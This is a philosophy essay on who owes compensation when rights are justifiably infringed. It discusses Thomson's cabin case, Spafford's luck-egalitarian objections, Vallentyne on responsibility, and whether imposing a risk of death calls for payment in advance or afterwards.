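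Steel proposes that the people whose interests justify the infringement should pay, and that a person's interests may include those of someone to whom they stand in a special relation. On this view, a father who drives his own child to hospital owes his neighbour for any plantings he damages on the way. With some exceptions, a stranger who drives the child has at most a reason to pay, and the child's family should presumably pay instead. Thomson discusses only whether the driver and the neighbour should share the cost, and doesn't mention the child's parent, who seems the obvious person to ask for payment.

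Steel also suggests that people don't always owe compensation for costs that the other person had a duty to bear anyway, which points to another way of dividing the cost. Suppose the neighbour would have had a duty to give up $100 if that had been the only way to get a dying child to hospital. The neighbour might then have to bear the first $100 of the damage and could claim the other $800. Steel doesn't work out the amounts, and notes that some duties to help may exist only on condition that someone pays the helper back. Still, this method has an advantage over equal shares, because the neighbour's claim doesn't shrink when fewer people are in the car.

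Spafford mentions in a footnote a proposal by Adina Preda that is closer to Thomson's common project. Preda suggests that in some cases where enforcing one claim unavoidably infringes another, everyone who had a duty corresponding to the first claim should share the cost. If the sick child has a claim against the whole village for help, the whole village should pay for the plantings.

### Reasons for owing less

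In the same chapter Thomson lists reasons someone who breaks a promise might not owe the full cost of the resulting loss. The loss may be far greater than any reasonable person would have expected. If Thomson promises a student that she will be in her office at four, and he bets his house and car on it, she isn't liable for them when she fails to turn up. The victim may be able to absorb the loss much more easily than the promise-breaker, or may prefer to absorb it out of friendship. Insurance may cover it. There may be no loss, or one too small to bother about. Some losses, such as a death, are impossible to make good. And the promise-breaker may not have been at fault.

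Most of these reasons also apply to the cabin. A backpacker who opens one tin of soup has hardly caused a loss. An owner who is a friend may refuse the money, though the backpacker should still offer it. If the owner's insurer pays for the window, the owner can't also demand its full price from the backpacker, although the insurer might demand it.

The owner's wealth is a more doubtful reason for reducing what the backpacker owes. A rich shopkeeper may charge a poor customer the full price of a tin of soup, so it isn't obvious why a rich cabin owner should receive less than a poor one. The difference may be that the customer agreed to the price, while the backpacker had no chance to choose a cheaper cabin. The backpacker might also need years to pay a bill that the owner would barely notice.

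Lack of fault matters most here, because nobody who justifiably infringes a right is at fault for doing so. Thomson says only that lack of fault may suggest in some cases, "though certainly not in all cases", that the victim or someone else should bear the cost. If it always removed the duty to compensate, neither the backpacker nor Thomson's widget manufacturer would owe anything.

Spafford complains that Thomson and others who exempt blameless infringers give no principled reason for doing so. This overstates what Thomson says about fault, but the complaint is fair, because she doesn't tell us which cases are the exceptions. Spafford's own reason for exempting blameless infringers leads him to reject the compensation thesis altogether.

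### An email and a twin

Spafford's argument starts from two cases of mistake. In the first, a glitch sends an email in someone's name, permitting a costly act. In the second, adapted from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a woman's identical twin is a notorious mass murderer. Without the woman's knowledge, the twin has begun a killing spree, and the twin's picture is on the news. The woman's car breaks down in an unfamiliar neighbourhood, and she walks up to a resident to ask for help, but the resident knocks her unconscious before she can speak.

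Neither the email's recipient nor the resident is careless. The recipient could have telephoned the supposed sender to check, but Spafford doesn't think it was negligent to rely on a clear written permission. Both people acted on evidence that what they were doing was permissible, and neither had neglected to look for more. He then sets out three claims:

1. The recipient and the resident infringed someone's claim.
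2. The compensation thesis is true, so each of them has a unique duty to compensate the victim.
3. It would be unfair to make them bear the cost of their mistakes, and no acceptable theory of rights can require something so unfair.

The three can't all be true, and Spafford gives up the second.

A defender of the compensation thesis might deny that any claim was infringed, but Spafford argues that this is hard to do. The supposed sender didn't consent, since she didn't write the email, know about it, or want what it permitted. The woman didn't forfeit her claim against attack, because she only asked for help. A specificationist could add an exception for people with convincing evidence, but Spafford replies that this would make the attack permissible, and he thinks it was not.

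That reply won't persuade someone who thinks permissibility depends on the evidence a person has. But the exception is also implausible because it would mean that the innocent twin lost her right against this attack when the resident saw her sister's face on television. The resident's evidence may be a good reason not to blame the resident, but it seems irrelevant to what the twin is entitled to. So Spafford is probably right to keep the first claim.

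### Jorgensen's reply

Renée Jorgensen's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (2019) defends making people pay for blameless mistakes. She holds that culpability affects whether someone deserves blame or punishment, but not whether they owe compensation. Spafford treats her argument as the best way to resist his third claim.

Jorgensen's paper is mainly about when people's behaviour counts as consent. If a woman wanders into an auction and raises her hand, Jorgensen thinks the auctioneer may record a bid even if the woman didn't know the custom, unless he can tell that she didn't. The woman bears the cost because she was responsible for a signal others could reasonably rely on. But many mistakes about consent don't come from anything the victim did. If people owe compensation only for culpable mistakes, victims bear the losses from all the blameless ones. Jorgensen compares a blameless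 mistake to a sensible bet that loses, since the gambler still has to pay.

Jorgensen adds that some people suffer more of these mistakes than others. Suppose a society has a bad convention that leads people to read one group's refusals as agreement. Members of that group will suffer one blameless infringement after another, and if the infringers never pay, the victims' losses will accumulate. The only justification anyone could give them for this is that other people are prone to trespass against them. She thinks the case for charging infringers is stronger still when they benefit from the mistake and the victim doesn't.

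Spafford accepts that it would be unfair to leave the victim with the whole cost, but he thinks Jorgensen has overlooked a third option, splitting it. If the email leads to a loss of $900, the sender and the recipient should bear $450 each. Neither is to blame, so he thinks it would be arbitrary to make either of them pay the full amount.

Spafford treats repeated infringements similarly. Suppose two people each blamelessly cause the same victim a $900 loss. If she split each loss with the person who caused it, she would bear $900 and each of them would bear $450. He instead divides both losses among all three, so each bears $600. The victim then bears no more than the others, but each infringer pays for part of the damage the other caused.

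Spafford's general rule is that if there are *n* equally well-off people and one of them blamelessly suffers a loss of *x*, each should end up bearing *x*/*n*. With 900 people and a $900 loss, each bears $1, so the victim receives $899 and the infringer pays no more than anyone else. Spafford seems to split the cost between infringer and victim only because he assumes throughout the paper, for simplicity, that nobody exists except the people he names.

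So the practical choice is between charging the infringer and setting up something like a public fund, and victims get nearly all their money back either way. This makes Spafford's position more attractive than an even split suggests. But where no such fund exists, Jorgensen's comparison is relevant again, because if the other 898 people don't pay, either the infringer or the victim has to cover their shares. Jorgensen has given reasons for choosing the infringer.

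The two-person example is also misleading because it doesn't show where Spafford and the compensation thesis disagree. The thesis requires infringers to make good "at least part" of the loss, and a recipient who pays $450 of $900 has done that, so a supporter could accept Spafford's split as the right amount in this case. Spafford denies that the infringement gives the recipient any more reason to pay than a bystander has, and this disagreement appears only when there are bystanders.

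### Luck egalitarianism

Spafford's preference for sharing the cost comes from luck egalitarianism, a theory of how a society should distribute "advantage", which means welfare, resources, or whatever else matters in a just distribution. Luck egalitarians think it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others unless the inequality corresponds to a choice the worse-off people made. Spafford calls such a choice "sanctionable". The choice need not be wrong, and on some versions of the theory, making a risky investment is enough.

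Spafford explains the idea with three people left in untreatable pain by coyote bites. The first was bitten as a baby on a front step. Luck egalitarians think the baby's better-off neighbours owe some compensation in later life, because the baby did nothing by choice to bring about the injury. The second decided to wrestle a coyote for fun, and the neighbours owe that person nothing. The third went for a run in a safe part of a city, where a coyote that had just escaped from the zoo leapt out of a bush. Spafford thinks we should treat the runner like the baby.

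Spafford uses the runner's case to revise an account by Jens Damgaard Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen, on which a choice is sanctionable if it creates a cost that someone has to bear. By that standard, going for the run was sanctionable, since the coyote would otherwise have bitten nobody. Spafford therefore adds that the person must be blameworthy for the cost. They are blameworthy only if the evidence they had, or should have gathered, indicated that their choice would create it.

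Luck egalitarianism, as Spafford interprets it, conflicts with the compensation thesis. It gives people a right to their fair share of advantage, and a person's share alone is reduced only if that person is blameworthy for a cost. Under the compensation thesis, the email recipient loses part of their share despite being blameless. Anyone who accepts the thesis therefore has to reject this version of luck egalitarianism. Spafford considers this a serious drawback, though he concedes that libertarians won't mind.

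Many egalitarians might not mind either, because few luck egalitarians describe their theory as a set of rights that individuals hold against each other. The theory also isn't designed to divide a particular loss. It supports equal shares only if everyone was equally well off beforehand. If the supposed sender of the email was already much richer than the recipient, and had no claim to be richer, a luck egalitarian could leave the sender with the whole loss.

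A supporter of the compensation thesis might suggest that people can lose part of their share either by being blameworthy for a cost or by infringing a right. Spafford calls this arbitrary because blamelessness would then protect the runner but not the recipient. But the runner hurt nobody else, whereas the resident in the other case knocked out a woman who had a claim against being knocked out. Spafford would say that treating this difference as decisive assumes the compensation thesis, though his opponents can answer that ignoring it assumes the thesis is false.

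An argument from self-defence may help settle how to divide the cost. Steel imagines that I attack you because I reasonably but mistakenly think you are attacking me. You can stop me only by throwing a chest of mine, containing £10,000, at me. Most people think you may defend yourself this way. If you may impose a £10,000 cost on me to prevent the harm, Steel asks, why may you not take the same amount from me afterwards to repair it?

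Spafford suggests a possible answer, without committing himself to it. Luck egalitarianism might apply only to costs that people can divide, and the usual rules of self-defence to harms that they can't. An injury has to fall on one person or the other, so you may throw the chest, but people can share a money loss afterwards. However, losing the £10,000 in the chest is also a money loss, and neither of us is to blame for it. In a world of two people, Spafford's rule would seem to require you to pay me £5,000, even though I attacked you. This is a reason to think that the attacker's mistake affects who should pay, even when nobody is to blame for it.

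### Six arguments for the compensation thesis

Spafford considers six arguments for the thesis and rejects them all. One appeals to the view, common among luck egalitarians, that people should bear the costs of their choices. On this argument, the email's recipient gambled that the message was genuine and lost. Spafford replies that the same reasoning would make the runner bear the full cost of the coyote bite. He also answers Davis's worry that it would be unfair for a right holder to bear the cost of the right's infringement. He says that once we see that charging a blameless infringer is also unfair, it no longer seems unfair for the right holder to bear half.

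Lomasky argued that the backpacker should pay because the damage served the backpacker's own projects. Like Montague, Spafford points out that someone other than the infringer may benefit from an infringement. He also argues that in a luck-egalitarian society, nobody keeps such benefits to themselves. Suppose such a society has only two people, and a blameless infringement gains the infringer $1,000 and costs the victim $600. The infringer would first cover the victim's loss and then split the remaining $400, leaving each of them $200 better off. Spafford interprets the compensation thesis as requiring the infringer to pay another $600, which would leave the infringer $400 worse off and the victim $800 better off.

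A supporter of the thesis doesn't have to ask for the second payment, because no loss remains to compensate. The example also depends on a redistribution that real societies don't carry out. Spafford agrees that an infringer who kept the whole $1,000 would have to pay, though he would base this duty on luck egalitarianism. So in practice, Lomasky's argument and Spafford's theory both imply that this infringer must compensate for the loss.

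Two further arguments concern what compensation expresses or teaches. If the email's recipient did not owe compensation, the email case and the coyote case would seem to end the same way, with everyone sharing the cost, even though only the recipient infringed a claim. Spafford answers that the recipient can mark the difference by apologising. Jorgensen argues that paying for a mistake can alert people to the bad convention that caused it. Spafford points out that nobody has shown this, and suspects that an apology would teach more, because people can pay without understanding what they did wrong.

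An apology is a good substitute in his cases because the recipient and the resident did something they shouldn't have. It doesn't work as well for the backpacker, who acted rightly and, on Feinberg's view, should express regret. If the backpacker has nothing to apologise for, payment may be the clearest way left to acknowledge that the chairs belonged to someone else.

The last argument is Gardner's continuity thesis. Spafford objects that the reasons that survive an infringement may apply to other people as much as to the infringer. Every passenger wants the buses to keep running, so a cheque from any of them would help as much as one from the passenger who didn't pay. If Gardner replies that the passenger who didn't pay has a special reason to make up for it, Spafford thinks Gardner has assumed what he set out to prove.

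This objection is weaker when the reasons behind a duty are more personal. The parent who misses the trip to the beach can't make up for it by sending a neighbour with the children, because part of the point was for the parent to be there. But a chair's owner can sit equally well on a replacement that somebody else bought.

### Whether the argument reaches the backpacker

If Spafford is right that the resident acted impermissibly, then in Thomson's terms the attack on the twin was a violation with an excuse, while the backpacker's break-in was a justified infringement. Charging the resident or the email's recipient seems unfair because they had no reason to expect a debt. The backpacker, however, knows that the chairs belong to someone else and that burning them will deprive the owner of them, so the justification does not by itself mean that the backpacker should owe even less than the resident.

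The third claim in Spafford's trilemma is therefore much less plausible in the backpacker's case. It doesn't seem unfair to ask people to pay for damage they knowingly did to someone else's property for their own benefit. Spafford acknowledges in a footnote that his paper could also support a smaller exception, covering only costs the infringer couldn't foresee. With that exception, a compensation thesis would avoid the trilemma when the infringer couldn't have known about the cost, and would still apply to the backpacker.

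Steel doubts that a choice like the backpacker's can explain who should pay, because someone who breaks a window to avoid freezing chooses to live only in a "thin sense". That seems right about the decision to break in. But the backpacker makes other decisions over three days, such as whether to burn the pine chairs or the antique desk, and expecting to pay for the damage is a good reason to spare the desk.

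Spafford's argument from luck egalitarianism is a stronger objection. Under it, people should bear a cost alone only if they are blameworthy, and nobody blames the backpacker. The break-in isn't sanctionable on Thaysen and Albertsen's account either, because that account covers only choices that leave people with less total advantage than they could have had, and the break-in did more good than any alternative. The blizzard then looks like bad luck for both the backpacker and the owner. If they were equally well off before it and nobody else existed, they would each bear $450 of a $900 bill.

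In a larger society, the backpacker would pay almost nothing, and everyone would contribute a little toward replacing every window and chair that people destroy in an emergency. A rich society could run such a scheme, and cabin owners might prefer it to trying to collect from hikers who have no money. But if the backpacker can easily afford the bill, it seems odd for thousands of strangers to pay for the backpacker's food.

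Luck egalitarians can avoid this result without giving up their verdicts about coyotes. The wrestler could foresee the bite, and the runner and the baby couldn't, so foreseeability separates the wrestler from the other two just as well as blame does. Spafford says his argument would still be valid if he required only foreseeability, though he thinks blameworthiness gives a less ad hoc explanation. A luck egalitarian who didn't require blame could charge the backpacker for the chairs, as long as the theory also counted choices that do more good than harm.

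### Paying for what you are responsible for

In *Responsibility and Compensation Rights*, Vallentyne (2009) develops a position on how much people owe when they intrude on someone's rights, without claiming to defend it in full. Foreseeability is central to this position. People who are responsible for violating a right, for example because they do so knowingly, owe compensation for all the resulting harm. If the intrusion wasn't wrong, or the intruder couldn't reasonably have known that it was, the intruder owes compensation only for the harm they are responsible for.

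Vallentyne (2011), in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, counts a person as responsible for an outcome only if the person caused it and it suitably reflects the person's own free choices. Someone who turns on a light and couldn't have known that a terrorist had wired the switch to a bomb causes the explosion but isn't responsible for it. A person can also be responsible for acting wrongly without being responsible for the harm that follows. Vallentyne's example is a trespasser who knows that the land is private but couldn't have known about the valuable flowers growing there.

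On his 2009 view, this trespasser has to pay for the flowers anyway because the trespasser knowingly violated a right. Suppose the backpacker crushes the same flowers, hidden under the snow, on the way to the cabin. The backpacker did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen the damage, so owes for the window and the furniture but not for the flowers. The rule applies similarly to the fire that spreads through a hidden fault in the chimney. If the window and chairs cost $900 and the fire does another $50,000 of damage, a burglar would owe $50,900 and the backpacker $900.

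This fits Thomson's idea that an unexpectedly large loss may be a reason to owe less, and explains why that reason applies only to some people. A burglar can't reasonably ask the owner to share the risk of a faulty chimney, because the burglar wasn't justified in lighting a fire there.

Vallentyne and Spafford disagree about the mistaken twin. In a very similar example of Vallentyne's, someone deliberately shoots an innocent person in the arm because all the available evidence suggests that the person is about to commit mass murder. Vallentyne says that the shooter can be responsible for the harm without being responsible for acting impermissibly. So his rule would charge the resident for the injuries that a person could expect from a blow to the head, whereas Spafford would have everyone share the cost of them. Under Vallentyne's rule, the email's recipient would owe compensation only if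 they could have foreseen that the act would cause the sender a loss.

Vallentyne's verdict about the resident seems better. The resident expected to hurt someone and thought the victim deserved to bear the cost. That belief was reasonable but false, and the woman had even less to do with it than the resident did.

The rule is hard to apply to the cabin because Vallentyne also says that people are arguably not responsible for what they do under irresistible duress, such as a credible threat to torture and kill their family. If a deadly blizzard counts as well, the backpacker isn't responsible for any of the harm and owes nothing. Fletcher's theory had the same problem with compulsion. Vallentyne could avoid it by saying that the backpacker was still thinking clearly and chose the break-in for good reasons, so the harm reflected the backpacker's own free choices.

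Responsibility also comes in degrees, though Vallentyne mostly treats it as all or nothing for simplicity. He has argued elsewhere that people are responsible only for the foreseeable change in probability that their choices produce. On that view, if the backpacker could tell that the old chimney had a 1 per cent chance of catching fire, they might be responsible for only $500 of the $50,000.

Vallentyne's rule determines what the owner can claim from the backpacker, but not who should bear the rest of the loss. Spafford's argument for sharing the cost is much more convincing here than it was for the chairs, because neither the owner nor the backpacker could have known about the chimney. The backpacker could pay $900 for the window and furniture, and an insurer or a public fund could spread the $50,000 over many people.

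## Deaths, irreparable losses and risks that may never cause harm

Money can replace a window or a chair, but not a life. In her 1976 lecture, which was mainly about killing, Thomson used compensation to argue that some rights concerning life aren't absolute either. She holds that people may kill an "innocent threat", someone who endangers their life through no fault of their own, but must pay compensation. Suppose a gust of wind blows a hiker off a ledge towards a climber below, who can survive only by pushing the hiker into a ravine. On Thomson's view, the climber may push but owes compensation for taking the hiker's life.

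Thomson doesn't think that someone who kills a villain in self-defence owes the villain's heirs anything. That is easy to accept, because the villain brought the harm on himself. But she says the same about the trolley driver who turns onto a side track and kills one worker to save five. This is harder to explain, because the worker is as innocent as the falling hiker and, unlike the hiker, doesn't threaten anyone.

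### Who should pay for a justified killing

In the case of the child strapped to an attacker's tank, Feinberg thinks the attacker's target may blow up the tank and owes the attacker nothing, but would have a strong obligation to "set things straight somehow" with the child's parents. He calls the child an innocent threat, which isn't quite right, since the tank is the threat and the child only shields it. Thomson distinguishes threats from shields, but doesn't mention compensation for the child.

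The climber and the tank's target both kill to save themselves, while the trolley driver saves other people. The driver's lack of gain can't alone explain why the driver owes nothing, because the rescuer who takes the steak gains nothing either, and Thomson says that the rescuer must pay. The fact that money can't make up for a death can't alone explain it either, because the climber also causes a death. Thomson might say that people owe nothing for a loss they neither benefit from nor can repair, but she doesn't offer this or any other explanation.

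Even if the driver owes nothing, the five workers or the railway might. The five are alive because the trolley turned, and the railway ran a trolley whose brakes failed. On Steel's proposal, the people whose interests justified the infringement should pay, and here those people are the five workers. If the dead worker's family needed $500,000, each of the five would owe $100,000.

The trolley case is a counterexample to the compensation thesis only if the driver infringed the worker's right and owes nothing. The thesis would then need an exception, since it makes the infringer liable. But the case would still be compatible with the weaker view that someone, not necessarily the infringer, owes compensation for every infringement that causes a loss. A specificationist could instead conclude that the worker had no right that the driver not turn the trolley. The fact that the driver owes nothing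 isn't enough to support that conclusion, because the worker has done nothing to lose a right that the falling hiker keeps.

### What money can do for the survivors

No payment can fully compensate a dead person in either Nozick's sense or Goodin's, so a payment to the family must have some other purpose.

Compensation after a death can cover the family's own losses, such as a dead parent's wages, but the amount then depends on who survives. The child on the tank earned nothing, so her parents might be due little more than funeral costs, and Feinberg surely meant more than that. If she were an orphan, there might be nobody to pay at all, but that wouldn't show that she had no right to life. A debt to survivors is therefore a much poorer test of whether a right was infringed than the debt for the steak, which the rescuer owes to the person whose right they infringed.

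Compensation can also express regret. Hayenhjelm compares the members of a dining club, who regularly wrecked restaurants and paid generously for the damage, with a child who breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner an entire seashell collection. The child's offer covers almost none of the loss, but it expresses regret, which the club's payments do not. The girl's parents might value a gesture like the child's more than a cheque.

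However, someone who makes what Hayenhjelm calls an apologetic payment admits that the act was inappropriate and expresses an intention not to repeat it. The tank's target can't honestly do either. A more limited regret that Hayenhjelm describes in another case would fit better. People who agree to build a nuclear power station can regret that its neighbours have to bear more of the risk, without regretting the power station. Likewise, the target can regret that the shot killed the girl without regretting the decision to fire.

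### A right not to be harmed without reimbursement

In the paper about the locked box, Thomson considered another way payment might matter. She was asking why the rescuers may override the owner's refusal when the box and the drug are of little value to the owner, but not when they are of immense value.

Her preferred answer is that a right becomes more stringent, or harder to override, the more its holder values what it protects. She also sets out a second answer, in which the right's stringency stays the same but the owner has another right too. The simple right is that nobody break the box and take the drug without consent. The more complex right is that nobody do this without consent and then fail to reimburse the owner for at least some of the cost. A child's life overrides the simple right but not the complex one. If the box and drug are worth little, the rescuers can pay later, so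 they infringe only the simple right. If the value is immense, they can't pay even a meaningful part of it, so going ahead would violate the complex right.

Rescuers who pay have still infringed the simple right, whereas a backpacker who pays infringes nothing if the cabin's owner has a stay-out-or-pay right, as some specificationists might hold.

On the second answer, being unable to pay can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Suppose two people could each save the child by breaking the same $50 box, but one has the money and the other will never have any. Only the one with the money may save the child, and the other must let the child die, which is hard to believe. Thomson adds in a footnote that the complex right is surely not infinitely stringent, so something could override it. A defender might say that a child's life does so when the unpaid cost is only $50. But then the right's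 stringency depends on how much the owner stands to lose, which the second answer was supposed to avoid.

Thomson doesn't object to the complex right, but she thinks we can explain the cases without it. Her own answer also explains why the right to life is more stringent than the right not to have an arm broken, and why that right is more stringent than most property rights. She admits that this doesn't prove her answer. Her answer does at least permit the penniless rescuer to save the child.

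When someone is killed, the complex right adds nothing to the right not to be killed. Nobody can reimburse a person they have killed, so anyone who infringes the right not to be killed also infringes the right not to be killed without reimbursement. If saving five lives couldn't override the second right, the trolley driver would have to go straight on and kill the five. Anyone who agrees with Thomson that the driver may turn has to say either that people don't have the second right or that saving enough lives overrides it.

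*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018) takes up a similar idea about public policy and examines whether it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle. The aim is to find a principle that would rule out the kind of large-scale risks that have ended in catastrophe without halting desirable progress. Death is irreparable, so a principle against every risk of irreparable harm would forbid people to drive to the shops. A usable principle would have to specify how likely or how widespread the irreparable harm must be for imposing the risk to be wrong.

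### The stove and the neighbour

The hiker asleep in the cabin's loft woke up unhurt after the backpacker's fire got out of control. If the backpacker infringed any of the hiker's rights, it was a right not to be put at risk.

In *Imposing Risks*, Thomson imagines that she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She claims that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. In *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), Zimmerman argues that these claims can't both be true. He accepts that she was permitted to turn on the stove, so he denies that she ought not to have caused the death.

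The conflict is easy to see if leaving the stove off was the only way to avoid killing the neighbour. In that case, if she ought not to have caused the death, it seems she ought to have left the stove off. A defender of Thomson could reply that the first claim takes account of all the facts, including the hidden fault in the stove, while the second takes account only of what she could have known.

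Without such a distinction, Zimmerman's argument is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether the neighbour's family has a claim to compensation. Someone can agree that the stove's owner did nothing she ought not to have done and still say that she infringed the neighbour's right to life. They would have to separate what she owed the neighbour from what she ought to have done overall, as Feinberg did with the backpacker.

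People usually turn on their stoves without killing anyone. A right against risk would cover these occasions too, whereas a right not to be killed covers only fatal accidents.

### McCarthy's right against risk

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. He accepts that nobody could then cook or drive without infringing someone's rights, but says that most of these infringements are permissible. How much good an act must do to justify a risk depends on the size of the risk, which he measures by multiplying the harm by its probability. So a 1 in 100 chance of a harm of 100 units counts the same as the certainty of a harm of 1 unit. The pleasure of a drive may justify a tiny risk to people near the road, but in normal circumstances no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation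 without their consent.

McCarthy reports that Thomson found it odd to say that someone infringes a right just by driving past another person. She considered but rejected the view that people have a right only against high risks. McCarthy argues against that view with the example of a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour will bear a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each bear a 1 in a million risk. If only the first risk counts as high, using the pond infringes a right and using the river doesn't, even though the expected number of deaths is one for the river and only a hundred-thousandth for the pond.

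That is a good reason not to draw a line between high and low risks. It is a weaker reason to think that each person by the river has a right against the risk, because we could object to the expected death without mentioning rights. McCarthy admits that it is unclear how the rights of many people add up.

McCarthy gives a better example, in which a Sunday driver's outing has one chance in a million of killing Jones, whose house is close to the route. The drive is clearly permissible, but many people think it would be wrong to get the same pleasure by playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers. McCarthy suggests that the difference is in the intentions. The roulette player wants Jones to be at risk, whereas the driver would enjoy the drive just as much if Jones were away. If infringing someone's right on purpose is especially hard to justify, this explains why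 the game is wrong even though the danger is tiny, but only if the risk itself infringes a right.

He also argues that a right against risk explains why people may use proportionate force to stop someone who is about to impose a serious risk, but not to stop someone who is merely rude. This argument is less persuasive. People may protect themselves before they know whether harm will follow, so a right not to be harmed might justify the same force.

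### What someone loses by being at risk

Many philosophers doubt that the hiker in the loft lost anything. Perry argues in *Risk, Harm, Interests, Rights* that risk is not harm in itself. He also argues that in moral contexts the idea of imposing a risk is itself a moral one, because we need moral considerations to decide what to assume about the situation. Someone who knew everything about the chimney and the burning wood would have put the hiker's chance of dying at zero, knowing that the fire would go out. A careful person in the backpacker's position might have put it at 1 in 20. If the backpacker owes the hiker for the risk, we have to decide which figure to use, and we can't decide that from the physical facts.

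*Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022) gives a simpler reason to doubt that a risk is itself a harm. A harm must interfere with the victim's interests, and a risk can't. The hiker slept as well as if the fire had been safely in the fireplace.

Some philosophers disagree. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes two versions of the view that risk is harmful. The first is that being at risk is itself a loss of well-being, because it frustrates a preference or sets back an interest in autonomy. The second is that risk is harmful when it has bad consequences for the people who bear it. Only the first might apply to a hiker who slept through the fire and never learned of it, if the hiker wanted not to be in danger. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends an account of this kind, on which exposing people to a risk they don't want can harm them. Zhou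 acknowledges that the dominant view is the opposite.

But a person can infringe a right without causing harm. The man who drives his sick child across a neighbour's meadow infringes the neighbour's right but leaves the grass as it was. The 2022 paper allows that imposing a risk can be wrongful even though the risk isn't a harm. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013) describes John Oberdiek's attempt to explain why imposing a risk is prima facie wrong when no injury follows. The explanation can't appeal to the victim's distress, because that would be a separate effect of the risk.

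The backpacker may therefore have infringed one of the hiker's rights and still owe no money, for the same reason that the father owes nothing for crossing the meadow.

### Paying for a risk before or after the harm

McCarthy thinks people owe compensation for imposing a risk even when no harm follows, but usually don't have to pay anything. He compares two rules. Under the "Direct Payment Rule", whoever imposes a risk pays everyone who bears it. For example, someone who doesn't mind gambling with small sums would accept $10 for bearing a 1 in 10 risk of losing $100. Under the "Natural Lottery Rule", whoever imposes the risk pays for the harm only if it happens.

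He argues that the second rule also fully compensates everyone at risk. They lose nothing if the harm doesn't happen and receive full compensation if it does, so they are no worse off as long as they can be sure of the payment. On this view, the backpacker owed the hiker a guarantee of payment and had nothing left to pay after the fire went out.

McCarthy prefers the second rule because it is much easier to follow. If the risk of harm is 1 in 10,000, direct payment requires 10,000 times as many payments in the long run. It also requires people to find everyone they have endangered and work out the probability of harm, whereas the second rule only requires them to find the person they harmed. These are strong reasons for using the second rule when the harm is a dented car.

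His argument doesn't work for death. A person who dies is worse off whatever the family receives, so a guarantee of payment can't ensure that everyone put at risk ends up no worse off. This is a serious gap, because the harms he has in mind are mainly death and physical injury. The argument also depends on whether the person giving the guarantee can pay. If the backpacker was penniless, the hiker spent the night at risk with a worthless guarantee.

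Nozick had proposed something similar in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a book about what governments may do if individuals have strong rights. McCarthy notes that Nozick thought risk posed serious problems for a theory of natural rights. If people have a right against all risks, almost everything they do seems to be forbidden. According to Hayenhjelm, Nozick's solution is roughly that people may impose a risk without consent if they commit beforehand to compensating fully for any resulting harm.

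Fear complicates this solution. Nozick wrote about "free-floating" fear, which *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes as the fear of being harmed even when full compensation would follow. People can suffer this fear without ever being harmed, so a scheme that pays only victims leaves most frightened people uncompensated.

McCarthy suggests promising an extra sum to whoever suffers the harm, large enough that the chance of receiving it makes up for the fear. Suppose 1,000 people each suffer fear that $10 would make up for, and one of them will be harmed. Promising the victim an extra $10,000 would give each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving it. But all of them were certainly afraid, so it seems strange to compensate them with only a chance of money. If the harm is death, the money goes to the victim's heirs, and none of the frightened people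 receives any.

Hayenhjelm has a more basic objection to using compensation to justify a risk. Apologetic compensation can sometimes repair a wrong afterwards, but people who are still planning to impose a risk can offer only money or something else of value. A good offer may persuade people to consent, but Hayenhjelm doesn't think the offer makes the risk permissible without their consent. She quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's complaint that on Nozick's view compensation becomes "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends".

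This objection succeeds if compensation is the only thing that is supposed to justify the risk. It doesn't apply to the backpacker, whose need for shelter justified the break-in on its own. Hayenhjelm allows that compensation can also make the distribution of burdens and benefits fairer when something else justifies the risk. People who live beside a power station can receive compensation for bearing more than their share of the danger, even if everyone agreed that the power station was worth building.

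### A village of 1,000 people

An example shows how much the timing of the payment matters. Suppose a factory exposes each of the 1,000 people in a nearby village to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death over the next year. The villagers get nothing from the factory, but it makes a valuable medicine for people elsewhere, and we assume this makes the risk permissible. We value each life at $10 million.

The company could pay in advance. A 1 in 10,000 risk of losing $10 million is worth $1,000, so it pays each villager $1,000, or $1 million in all. Or it could wait and pay $10 million to the family of anyone who dies. With 1,000 people at risk, the expected number of deaths is 0.1, so the expected bill is also $1 million. If the villagers' risks are independent of one another, the possible results are:

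| What happens | Chance | If the company pays in advance | If the company pays afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | About 90.5% | Every villager gains $1,000, and the company pays $1 million | Nobody receives anything, and the company pays nothing |
| One person dies | About 9% | Every villager has had $1,000, including the one who dies, and the company pays $1 million | One family receives $10 million, the other villagers receive nothing, and the company pays $10 million |
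| Two or more die | About 0.5% | As above, with nothing extra for the families | Each family receives $10 million, and the company pays at least $20 million |

If the company has to pay only after harm occurs, it will probably pay nothing. A company that might go bankrupt has a further reason to prefer paying afterwards, since it would never have to pay more than it owned. If it did go bankrupt, the villagers would bear part of the cost.

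Advance compensation is better for the villager who dies, who has $1,000 to spend while alive, but much worse for the family, who get no more than the neighbours who lost nobody. A villager with three young children might therefore prefer the company to pay afterwards, while one with no close relatives would want the $1,000 in advance.

A figure like $10 million for a death usually comes from what people accept for bearing small risks. If they ask for $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, dividing $1,000 by that risk gives $10 million. Hardly any of them would agree to be killed for that sum. Paying people in advance for a risk could leave them no worse off by their own standards, which no payment after death could do. Irreparable loss is therefore a reason to pay in advance, despite the practical advantages of paying afterwards.

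### Why equal totals don't make the schemes equally fair

Endörfer raises the strongest objection to relying on advance payments. In his example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Ten million people bear the same one-in-a-million risk. If $500,000 would make up for the loss of an arm, paying everyone 50 cents in advance has the same expected total, $5 million, as paying each victim $500,000. But it seems callous to tell Jeb that he has had his 50 cents and that nobody owes him anything more.

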